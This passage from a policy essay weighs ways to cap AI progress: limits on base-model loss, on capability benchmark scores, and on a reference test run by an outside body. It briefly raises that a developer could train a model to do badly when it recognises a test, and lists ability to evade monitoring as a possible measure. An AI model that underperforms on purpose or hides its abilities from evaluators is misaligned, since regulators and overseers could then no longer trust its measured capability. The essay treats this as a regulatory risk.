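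How much a cap would slow progress is partly an empirical question. Ivanov estimated each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for the tokenizer. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held under a cap, AI would keep improving at about 52% of its usual speed, with a wide uncertainty range of 35 to 75%.

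The true share could be higher, judging by OpenAI's models. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 and gained 18 points on Epoch AI's index with almost no change in loss. That is nearly three times Ivanov's rate. The first reasoning models were probably an unusually large step, but a cap would give companies a strong reason to look for another. Ivanov doubts that his estimate would hold once later training became the only way to improve.

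Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour a cap on loss, because a partial limit is better than none and could serve as a basis for others. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the pause finding better training methods and then use them all at once when the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues accept this, but answer that the time gained may outweigh the drawbacks of the later jump. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

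Kaplan's third objection seems to be a reason to limit reinforcement learning too, rather than to leave pretraining unrestricted. His first objection is harder to answer, because better auditing can't make a base model's loss reflect later training. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for a second measure, and Kaplan proposes three: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

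### Limits based on capability scores

A capability score for the finished model reflects the gains from reinforcement learning, better data and most other improvements. It is closer to what lawmakers care about than loss or a count of operations. But the full score is available only once the model is finished, whereas a developer can check the loss throughout pretraining and stop before it crosses a limit.

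Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Once models answer 98 of a test's 100 questions correctly, the test can no longer separate a good model from a much better one, and the remaining two questions may have errors in their answer keys. An index can add harder tests, but it then needs a way to put old and new results on one scale. Epoch AI's table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, without any margin of error, because these two models fix the scale, as the old metre bar fixed the metre. If their makers withdraw them, nobody outside those companies can run a new test on them.

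The choice of tests makes little difference for the four models in Kaplan's comparison. Each model's scores on Anthropic's version of the index and Epoch AI's differ by less than two points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by 14 points a year, so two points are about seven weeks of progress.

At the frontier, statistical uncertainty is larger than that. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9). A limit of 162 would fall between them, although the tests can't show which is more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

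The score also depends on how the tester uses the model. A clearer prompt, a web search tool or permission to reason for longer can all raise it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer, scores three points more. A limit of 160 would stop only the Pro version, even though the two might differ only in a setting. A developer who wanted to stay below the limit could choose a low setting for the test, or train the model to do badly when it recognises a test. Hiding the model's ability in this way would be as much of a problem as artificially raising its loss.

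### A reference test in outside hands

Pachocki's essay doesn't say who should run the test. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges the results, and they think such a party could easily make a shared dataset. The first dataset would be easy to make, but keeping the test valid for several years would be harder.

The body would need text that no developer has trained on. New text meets this requirement at first, but if it is public, the next generation of models may learn from it. The body therefore has to keep the text secret or replace it regularly. Secrecy makes testing harder, because developers can train on any text the body sends them, and a thief could steal any models they send to the body. A sealed computer inside the developer's data centre might avoid both risks, if both sides trust it.

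Replacing the text brings back the problem the EU had with its driving tests. Suppose one model scores 0.325 bits per byte on the old text and 0.390 on the new one, a ratio of 1.2. A model with different training data might have a ratio of 1.15, so no single conversion factor would be fair to both. The body could reduce the difference by using many kinds of text, testing a range of models on both the old and new text, and publishing the results before it changes the limit.

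It would also need a lot of text. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2. Two random samples of 10,000 tokens from the same source would typically differ in average loss by about 0.03, more than OpenAI's models improved in a year before 2026. With a million tokens in each sample, the typical difference falls to about 0.003. Real samples would have to be even larger, since neighbouring tokens in a program tend to be similarly hard to predict.

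Like the reference method for fine particles in the air, the test would define the quantity it measures, so its instructions would have to be just as detailed, specifying the text, the unit, how much earlier text the model is given and which version of the model to test. Companies could keep using their own tests during training, as state agencies use faster air monitors, if they regularly compared the results with the reference test.

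To test a finished model, the testing body would have to fix the prompts, the tools and the computation allowed for each answer. That would make scores comparable, but some models would do better with other settings. The body could run a second test in which its own experts try to get the best performance they can within a fixed budget. If the law is about what a model can do, the higher of the two scores should count, because users will look for better settings too.
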